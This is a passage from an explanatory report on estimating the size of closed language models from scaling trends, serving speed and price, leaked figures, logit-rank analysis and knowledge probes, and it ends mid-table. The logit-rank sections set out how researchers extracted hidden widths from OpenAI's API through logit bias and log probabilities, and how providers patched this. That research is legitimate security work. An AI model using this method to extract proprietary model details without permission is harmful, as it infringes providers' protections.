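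Researchers who do want to measure technical progress usually estimate how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues model the capability score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b stands for the quality of the method. They estimated k within three families of models, in each of which Meta had used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore give up 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 on the logarithm of compute and stay level, and e^1.77 is about 6. The compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

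The range around that six runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models. With k from the Llama 2 family the central estimate is 4, and with k from Llama 3.1 it is 20. The paper reports no explanation for why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from extra compute, and it treats the estimate of 20 as less reliable.

Other approaches give lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain in training efficiency over about a decade at 3,360 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. These figures are equivalent to 2.3 and 2.7 times a year over ten years. Most of the gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and most of the rest came from Chinchilla's better split between parameters and text. Nearly every current language model uses both, so neither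 explains much of the difference in size between two of them. The other innovations the paper counts add a factor of only 2.6 in total.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models rather than training them. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins and cheaper chips, they restricted the data to open models, which any company can serve, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about a factor of 3 a year. The price drop also varied with ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it was a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest.

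If the compute needed for a given quality falls sixfold in a year, a developer who follows the Chinchilla split takes half of the saving (on a logarithmic scale) from the parameters and half from the tokens, so the size needed falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The wide range of 1 to 50 for the compute saving becomes 1 to 7 for size. Both the estimate of 2.4 and the upper limit of 7 are well short of the Densing Law's 11. Overtraining, distillation (which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude) or leaked benchmark questions could each account for much of the difference, but nobody has a good breakdown.

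### When better does mean larger

If one developer trains two models on the same text, by the same method and at about the same time, nearly every factor other than size that affects quality is the same for both. D is the same, so in the loss formula only a difference in N can make one model better. The better of the two is therefore usually the larger one.

The three Llama families support this. Meta trained the models within each family on similar amounts of text, so those trained with more compute mostly had more parameters, and Ho and colleagues found that capability rose with compute in all three families. But the slopes differ, so even in these favourable conditions an outsider can use capability to rank the models by size but not to reliably estimate the ratio of their sizes. A lead of 0.3 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale would correspond to about 4.5 times the compute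 in the Llama 2 family and about 12 times in Llama 3.1.

The families date from 2023 and 2024, and the "trained alike" condition has become harder to meet since. A developer may distil the small members of a family from the large one, or give one member more reinforcement learning than the others. The most expensive version on a price list may be the same model set to reason for longer. Outsiders generally can't check any of this for closed models.

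The rule also goes out of date quickly. At the central estimate of sixfold a year, sixteen months of better methods improve a model about as much as ten times the compute would. Alibaba's open Qwen models show that the rule can fail even sooner. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, and it took roughly a tenth of the training compute. The two base models score very close to each other on benchmarks. After post-training, and with reasoning switched on, the newer model is clearly better, so applying the family rule across the two generations would wrongly identify it as the larger.

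## Estimating size from price, speed and reported figures

A larger model generally takes more hardware to run, regardless of how good its answers are. Users can't see the hardware, but they can time how fast a model writes and look up its price. Estimating a parameter count from that speed and price is called inference economics, where "inference" means running a finished model. Many people skip the calculation and use a number from an executive, a leak or a research paper.

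### The memory-bandwidth limit

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips fetch the active parameters from memory and then multiply by them. When a server handles a single user, fetching takes longer than multiplying, so the speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

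The H200, a chip made by NVIDIA, has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. A server with eight of them can read 38.4 terabytes per second. If a user receives 60 tokens a second, the server can read at most 38.4 trillion / 60 = 640 billion bytes for each token. A model that stores each parameter in one byte can then have at most about 640 billion active parameters, and a model that uses half a byte can have twice as many. In general:

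active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

Real models can be far below this limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips could in theory serve GLM-5, an open model, to a single user at 3,047 tokens a second. Together the chips read 64 terabytes per second, and the model needs about 21 gigabytes per token. Someone who timed GLM-5 at 100 tokens a second on those chips would get a limit of 640 gigabytes per token, about thirty times what the model needs.

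### What moves the limit

An outsider rarely knows what hardware a closed model runs on or how the developer has set it up. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how these choices affect speed and cost.

The most important choice is batching. Since fetching is the slow part, a server fetches the parameters once and uses them for many users' tokens at the same time. By Erdil's formula, an H200 with one-byte parameters can batch about 200 requests before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

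But each conversation also has a cache, in which the model keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text. The chips have to read every user's cache as well as the parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the minimum time per token as

time = (users × cache size + parameter size) / memory bandwidth

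It uses the example of Llama 2 13B, which has 26 gigabytes of parameters at two bytes each. A conversation of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 gigabytes of cache. On eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, one user could get about 200 tokens a second, but eight users would get about 82 each. Estimating the model's size from 82 tokens a second and the chips' memory bandwidth gives 40 billion parameters, about three times the true number.

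Batching also changes how much of a mixture-of-experts model the chips read, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the model uses one expert in every s for each token, and b users share the batch, the share of experts that the chips read is on average

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Mistral Small 4 uses 4 of its 128 experts, so s is 32. With one user the chips read 3% of the experts, with 32 users 64%, and with 100 users 96%. (The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts.)

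This is why total parameters stay hidden. Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active and 1.05 trillion total parameters, would barely fit into the memory of eight H200s at one byte per parameter. A single user would get at most about 780 tokens a second. With a batch large enough to need every expert, each user would get at most about 37, even before counting the caches. An outsider who timed the model at 60 tokens a second would get the same estimate as before, 640 billion parameters, which is thirteen times the active count and well below the total.

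Adding chips adds bandwidth, but the chips have to exchange partial results several times in each layer, which takes longer with more chips. For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, at two bytes per parameter, Erdil's simplest formula gives about 155 tokens a second with 8 chips, a maximum of 234 with 26, and 159 with 104. So even an outsider who knew the model couldn't tell from its speed whether it ran on 8 chips or 104.

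Quantisation means storing the parameters in fewer bytes. Halving the bytes per parameter doubles the number of parameters that a given speed allows. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 can't do 4-bit arithmetic but can serve models with 4-bit parameters, so half a byte per parameter is a realistic assumption for it. The actual gain in speed is smaller than the reduction in bytes. In Erdil's fuller model, going from 16 bits to 4 raises Llama 3 70B's speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second.

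In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects and replacing that one. A well-designed check leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The chips fetch the large model's parameters only once for several tokens. With five drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, one pass yields (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens, so the 640 billion figure is no longer a limit.

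The table shows how much the estimate changes when only one of these assumptions is varied, with speed fixed at 60 tokens a second per user.

| Assumption | Most active parameters |
|---|---|
| Eight H200s, one byte per parameter, one user | 640 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 320 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 1.3 trillion |
| Half the bandwidth goes to caches | 320 billion |
| Sixteen H200s, ignoring the time for exchanging results | 1.3 trillion |
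| 3.4 tokens per pass, ignoring the small model's time | 2.2 trillion |

Erdil also gives a rule of thumb that produces an estimate rather than a limit. For dense models that providers serve about as fast as they can, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, close to the rule's predictions. The rule gives about 360 billion parameters for a dense model served at 60 tokens a second, using Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens a second as the baseline.

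Using the rule in reverse, to estimate size from speed, magnifies errors because the estimated size varies with the inverse square of the speed. According to Erdil, speculative decoding can double a model's speed, so an outsider who doesn't know a developer is using it can arrive at a quarter of the true size. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language summary of the paper, recommends the rule only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

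Speed alone can also fail to distinguish very different models. With speculative decoding and a sensible balance of speed and cost, Erdil's full model predicts 61 tokens a second for both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, if GPT-4 has the 1.8 trillion parameters reported in a leak. The chip costs differ, at $1.31 per million tokens for Llama and $4.53 for GPT-4. An estimate that uses both price and speed therefore has a better chance of telling such models apart.

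### Epoch AI's estimates of December 2024

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, used both to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were the figures at the time:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
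| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil assumed GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate the cost of serving it, and scaled-down versions of it, on H200s at $3 per chip-hour. For each version, the cost per token rises with speed. He judged that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters, for OpenAI to serve it comfortably at over 100 tokens a second and still profit at a price of $10. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

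Speed and price were less informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic might have been able to serve a model of GPT-4's size at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, so he concluded that the model was significantly smaller than GPT-4. He also noted that its speed hardly dropped on prompts of 100,000 tokens. His figure of 400 billion parameters was a guess, and he gave no margin of error.

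Both numbers depend on the companies' profit margins, which outsiders didn't know. The GPT-4o estimate also assumes that GPT-4o has the same proportions as GPT-4. If it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, it could have more parameters in total at a similar speed. An error in the leaked size of GPT-4 would matter less than one might expect, because the calculation concerns a hypothetical model of about 200 billion parameters, whatever GPT-4's true size is. But the claim that models had shrunk almost tenfold does depend on the leak.

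Erdil had better evidence that a smaller model could match GPT-4. Two models of known size, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), had higher combined benchmark scores than the original GPT-4. This made it plausible that GPT-4o was small, but didn't establish its actual size.

He gave four reasons why developers had moved to smaller models:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made overtraining worthwhile. He thought developers had also distilled their models from larger ones.
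- Developers switched from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla split.
- Models that reason at length write many more tokens per answer, and a smaller model writes them faster and more cheaply.
- Developers could spend compute on generating better training text instead of on a larger model.

### Whether models grew again

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue, because the switch to Chinchilla could happen only once and he thought demand would grow more slowly from then on. He gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and expected those models in the first half of 2025. He gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that.

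Nobody outside the companies can properly check the 80% forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published sizes for GPT-5 and Claude 4, the models Erdil named. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 very large, which fits the forecast, but didn't publish its size either. The most direct support comes from Elon Musk, the head of xAI. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he says the coming Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Those two would then have 3 trillion each, more than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4.

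Whether models have grown or shrunk may depend on whether one counts total or active parameters. Mistral AI's 2024 flagship, Mistral Large 2, was dense, while Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the company's published sizes, Large 4 has more than eight times as many total parameters as Large 2 but 60% fewer active ones. It is still smaller than GPT-4 reportedly was. If other developers have done the same, their models have grown in total parameters, the measure Erdil used, but shrunk in active parameters, which determine the arithmetic per token.

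The 60% forecast runs until 2028. Musk's figure for Grok 5 would be only about three times GPT-4's reported size, so nothing yet contradicts the forecast.

### What a price can show

A developer that wants to make money has to charge more than the chips cost, so a model's price can suggest its maximum size, as it did in Erdil's article. This requires a good guess at the profit margin and the hardware. Some people try to avoid these guesses by comparing models' prices directly.

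Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti tried this with a catalogue of about 276 models in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, presented at an Italian conference in June 2026. They fitted a power law to the input prices and parameter counts of the models whose size is known. The fit has an R² of 0.46, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation in price (on logarithmic scales). Separate fits for models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 gave R² values of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.58.

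They then used the yearly fits to estimate the sizes of closed models:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

The size estimate for GPT-5.2 is more than six times that for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.2 is cheaper, because one estimate uses the 2025 fit and the other the 2026 fit. Prices in the data rise more slowly than size, so a small difference in price produces a large difference in estimated size. Judging by the published estimates, doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by about eight in the 2025 fit and by four in the 2026 fit.

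For GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs $21, the method gives about 145,000 trillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues call this likely inaccurate, because no other model was so expensive, and say the method works only within the range of the data. But few models with a published size have more than one or two trillion parameters, so the estimates in the table are probably outside that range too. They also conflict with what large models cost to run. In 2024, Erdil estimated that serving a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 sells for $25 per million, so the top of its estimated range isn't credible, even with much better hardware.

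Another problem is that most models of known size are open. Any company can serve these, which tends to push their prices towards the cost of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic don't face that kind of competition for their own models, so they can charge a larger markup, which would make the regression overestimate the models' size.

A provider can also change a model's price without changing the model. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, one of its reasoning models, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). OpenAI said in its forum announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), that it had improved the software that serves o3, which it called the "same exact model". Willison also quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that OpenAI had not quantised the model and that the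 weights were the same. Under the 2025 fit, a fivefold price cut would reduce the estimated size by a factor of more than a hundred.

Competition may have played a part too. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance for a quarter of the price. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across the market. Among models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond, closed ones suddenly became cheaper and open ones did not, which suggests that competition, rather than better technology, lowered the price. Serving costs can also fall a long way without any change in model size. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal optimisations more than halved its cost of running models.

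Mistral AI says Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, so the model can be used to check estimates based on price. The company listed it at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, but charged half that at launch. The 2026 fit gives about 3.4 trillion parameters from the list price and about 0.85 trillion from the launch price. The launch price happens to give the closer estimate, even though it was a temporary discount.

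A price cut that comes with a new model is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, had cheaper hardware or accepted a lower margin, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

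### Grading reported figures

Some parameter counts are reported without any calculation, and how much to trust one depends mainly on its source. The most reliable are those that anyone can check against public weights, such as the count for Mistral Large 3. A developer's formal statement about a model whose weights it hasn't released is the next most reliable. The developer usually gives an exact number and specifies whether it covers total or active parameters, and a false number would embarrass the company if the weights came out later.

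An executive's remark is weaker evidence. Musk knows how large xAI's models are, but he told investors that Grok 5 had 6 trillion parameters while it was still in training. He had scheduled it for early 2026, but in September 2026 he announced Grok 4.7. His figure also doesn't specify how many parameters are active.

Musk's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. *Elon Musk Announces Grok 4.7 Launch with 2.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026), an unsigned news summary and not a strong source, reports that 2.1 trillion is a 40% increase over Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 would then have 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4. xAI may have made its model smaller between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

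The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 comes from a leak. Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong published an account of the model's architecture in July 2023, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* says that GPT-4 "reportedly" had this many parameters, while Erdil's newsletter article gives the number without that qualifier. So many people repeat the figure that it can look much better established than it is.

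The leaked size is consistent with GPT-4 Turbo's speed and price. According to Erdil's full model, OpenAI could serve the leaked architecture at up to 106 tokens a second if cost didn't matter, and at 61 tokens a second for $4.53 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens a second and was priced at $30 per million. A much smaller model could also have matched those figures, so this rough test doesn't confirm the leaked size.

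A number that researchers merely repeat is no more trustworthy for appearing in their paper. Microsoft's MEDEC paper, from late December 2024, tested language models on finding errors in medical notes. It listed GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at 200 billion, o1-preview at 300 billion, o1-mini at 100 billion, GPT-4o mini at 8 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion. The paper described most of these numbers as estimates, but many readers took them for inside information because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner.

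The MEDEC paper's figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o appeared about two weeks after Epoch AI published the same figure. The MEDEC team may have had another source, but without knowing what it was, we shouldn't treat the two figures as independent estimates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Erdil's guess of 400 billion is more than twice the paper's 175 billion, and Microsoft had no obvious way of knowing the size of Anthropic's model.

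## Estimating size from output probabilities and response times

Some developers' interfaces return the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. With enough of these probabilities, an outsider can measure one dimension of the network without relying on prices or leaks.

### Why the scores reveal the width

At each point in a text, a language model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden vector, and each token has its own fixed weights.

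The list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector. The first Llama models have 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary and widths from 4,096 to 8,192, so their scores can't all vary independently.

Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. If the two numbers in the hidden vector are x and y, let the scores be x, y, x + y, 2x − y and 3y − x. Three prompts might give these scores:

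| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (x = 2, y = 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 (x = 1, y = 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 8 |
| Prompt 3 (x = 3, y = −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 | −6 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that the third row is twice the first minus the second. Any further row would also be a weighted sum of the first two, because the model computes each row from only two numbers. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning that only two of its rows are independent, and this rank equals the model's width.

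The same holds for a real model with a width of 4,096. The first 4,096 prompts can give independent rows, but every later row is a weighted sum of those. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the rank cannot exceed the width. The two are equal if the prompts are varied enough and none of the model's dimensions is redundant.

Interfaces usually return log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) instead of scores. This makes little difference, because each log probability in a row is the score minus the same constant, and subtracting the row's average removes that constant. Rounding is a bigger problem, because computers round the scores and so no row is ever an exact sum of the others. Researchers therefore use a singular value decomposition, which measures how much the table varies in each independent direction. The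 variation drops sharply to almost nothing at the true width.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got within 1 of the published width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and further tests showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### The 2024 measurements

No commercial interface returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and also let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. By raising different tokens into the top five, a user could eventually reconstruct the whole list. Carlini and colleagues did this, with OpenAI's permission, for five of its models:

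| Model | Width | Cost of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the last two but allowed the other three because it had already retired those models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish a width for the version of gpt-3.5-turbo available in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was too high, because any corrupted list adds a spurious direction to the table, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two.

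The guess is reasonable but not certain. One of the widths OpenAI confirmed, 1,536, isn't a power of two, and neither are two of the four widths in the first Llama family. A width of 4,608, or nine times 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupted lists.

### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that since 3 March the logit bias had still affected which tokens the model wrote but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. The bias could therefore no longer be used to find the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

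This made the measurement more expensive but not impossible in principle. A user who can bias the scores can still find them by adjusting the bias until the model's top choice changes. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting a full set of lists this way from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000, compared with about $500 when the interface also returned log probabilities of the biased scores.

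According to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most providers now return one log probability per token and no longer offer the bias setting. Not all interfaces are that strict. OpenAI still documented the setting in July 2026, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, worked with 20 log probabilities from a single request on models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. (They used them to identify the number format of the scores. A model can store its parameters in a different format, so this doesn't settle the bytes per parameter in the memory-bandwidth limit.)

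A provider could also leave the interface open and falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look 1,024 wide by adding random noise in extra dimensions to its last step, and this hardly affected its predictions. A width measured on a closed model today therefore deserves less trust than the widths OpenAI confirmed.

### From width to size

The parameters of a dense model sit mostly in a stack of similar layers. The number of layers is the model's depth. In the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has four square matrices with width² parameters each. The feed-forward part expands the hidden vector to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width². Adding these up gives

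parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the rule gives 6.4 billion parameters, about a fifth below the model's actual size of 8.03 billion. Its layers differ a little from the standard design, which raises the rule's multiplier from 12 to 13, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores add another 1.05 billion parameters. With both corrections, the estimate matches the actual size.

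The rank gives only the width, so an outsider has to guess the depth from what other developers do. Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. If the width is instead 4,608, and depth grows in proportion to width, the same reasoning gives about 40% more parameters.

Developers follow this custom less closely at other widths. Among the 39 open models whose dimensions Ellis and colleagues list, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-3B are both dense and have a width of 2,048. The Llama model has 16 layers and 1.24 billion parameters, while the Qwen model has 36 layers and 3.09 billion parameters.

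The rule can't give the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model, even with the right depth. For example, the research institute AI2 has published a dense model, OLMo-2-1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048, but the dense model has 1.48 billion parameters and the other has 6.92 billion. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 small experts, and each token uses 8 of them. Those 8 together are exactly as large as the feed-forward part of a layer in the dense model. The other 56 add more than 5 billion parameters across all the layers without changing the width or depth.

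The rule estimates active parameters better than total parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, it gives 2.4 billion. The model has a little over 3 billion active parameters and 30.5 billion in total. But developers don't have to make the active experts as large as an ordinary feed-forward part, so an outsider can't rely on the rule even for active parameters.

### NightVision

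In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues studied how much an outsider can still learn from the stricter interfaces. Their method, NightVision, works without a bias setting, and the only log probability it needs for each token is that of the token the model wrote. It also uses the time the model takes to produce its first token.

The width still comes from the table's rank. Sending the same prompt repeatedly produces different tokens, and each new token fills another cell in that prompt's row. After enough repetitions, the same few thousand tokens have appeared for thousands of prompts, and those prompts and tokens form a smaller table without gaps. The smaller table's variation tails off gradually instead of dropping sharply, so NightVision has to estimate where the curve bends.

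On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. Mixture-of-experts models had the lowest average error, at 9%, but their total size is the hardest to infer from width. For the hardest dense models, the error was between 49% and 64%.

The depth comes from the response time. Before a model can write its first token, it has to process the whole prompt, and in a long prompt most of the work goes into relating every token to the others. The wait is then roughly

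time ≈ β × depth × width × (prompt length)² + α

where β and α depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues fitted both constants on models of known dimensions. Timing a new model on prompts of different lengths then gives its depth multiplied by its width, and dividing by the width gives the depth. A fuller version of the 12 × depth × width² rule turns these into a parameter count.

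When the team supplied the true width, NightVision's estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters. When NightVision estimated the width itself, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. If an estimate of 100 billion parameters is wrong by that much, the true number is either about 60 billion or about 290 billion. The true number is farther from the estimate on the high side because the errors are fractions of the true size. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were often over 100%.

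Even these figures make the method look somewhat better than it would be on a closed model. The team assumed it knew the exact vocabulary size, which matters little. Where possible, it also used each model's real internal proportions, such as the size of its feed-forward part, which nobody outside the company would know for a closed model.

NightVision is expensive. Measuring response times takes about 10 million tokens, but estimating the model's width takes more than 2 × 10¹¹ for models with billions of parameters. That would cost about $2 million at $10 per million tokens, but nearly all of them are input tokens, which would cost about $350,000 at GPT-5.2's input price of $1.75 per million. The largest runs used about 8 × 10¹¹ tokens across about 20 billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, that would take more than seven months, and the provider would presumably notice.

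Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision only on open models that they ran themselves, and give no estimate for any closed model. The largest had 30 billion parameters, and none was wider than 4,096. Even at that width, the largest runs weren't always enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, NightVision looked for the bend only up to 3,077, far below the true width of 4,096. Wider models need more tokens. Leading closed models are probably much wider, since a 65-billion-parameter model from the first Llama family had a width of 8,192.

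The timing formula would also be harder to transfer to a commercial service. In the tests, each model ran on a single chip and answered one request at a time. A commercial service spreads a model over many chips and handles many users at once, and the measured time includes any network or queue delay. The team transferred its formula between two kinds of NVIDIA chip with errors of about 50%, but to do this it timed several models on both. An outsider would need similar timings from the provider's servers.

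Newer designs also complicate the method. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models replace attention in some layers with an operation whose compute doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length, so the team had to fit them separately. The team also turned reasoning off in models that allowed it. If a closed model always reasons before it answers, the first token a user sees may arrive long after the model has finished processing the prompt, and the delay then depends more on the length of the reasoning than on the depth of the network.

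## Estimating size from the facts and texts a model remembers

The facts and texts a model has memorized are also evidence of its size. An outsider can measure this memorization from text answers alone, so the restrictions that providers placed on access to probabilities in 2024 don't prevent it.

### Facts take up space

A model can work out 37 × 48 from rules it has learned, but it can't work out the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine. If it reliably answers questions about facts like that, it must have stored them in its parameters.

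Each of these facts is small but can't be compressed much. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, specifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, cites two measurements of how many bits a model can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At the first rate, a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million founding years, and at the second, about 400 million.

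An outsider can't use these rates to convert a quiz score directly into a parameter count, because no quiz can cover everything a model knows. Correct answers to 1,400 such questions would account for about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters are enough to store. The outsider has to compare the model's score on a sample of questions with the scores of models whose size is public.

How much a model recalls also depends on how often it came across a fact in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and an automated system checked whether the references were real. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the team fitted this formula:

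quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the parameter count, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across four model families. Within single families it explains 74% to 94%, though each family has only three to six models.

In the steep part of the curve, ten times the parameters add about 0.22 to the quality score in the Llama family, and ten times as many works on a topic add about 0.08. Ten times as many works therefore raise the score about as much as 2.3 times the parameters. If the same trade-off holds across developers, a model whose training text covers obscure subjects unusually well could look larger than it is.

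The training text has to cover the specific fact as well as the subject. Most texts that mention a famous bridge, for example, don't say when it opened. In tests of well-known places and institutions, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models knew the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%.

### How the Knowledge Probes work

Li got the idea from three years of asking new models the same question about a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized that the contest existed but gave fake names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

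The test Li published in April 2026 has 1,400 questions. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 are about computer scientists and require the model to name the person's research field and a real paper, system, employer or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401, and Li wrote most of the rest himself. About 82% of GPT-5's questions were easy, whatever difficulty he asked for, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned.

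Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by giving them to six "landmark" models of increasing size. The smallest landmark that answers a question correctly determines the question's tier, and tier 7 holds the questions that none could answer. He dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, since those are often ambiguous. The last two columns of the table show how two other models did.

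| Tier | Landmark | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 99% |
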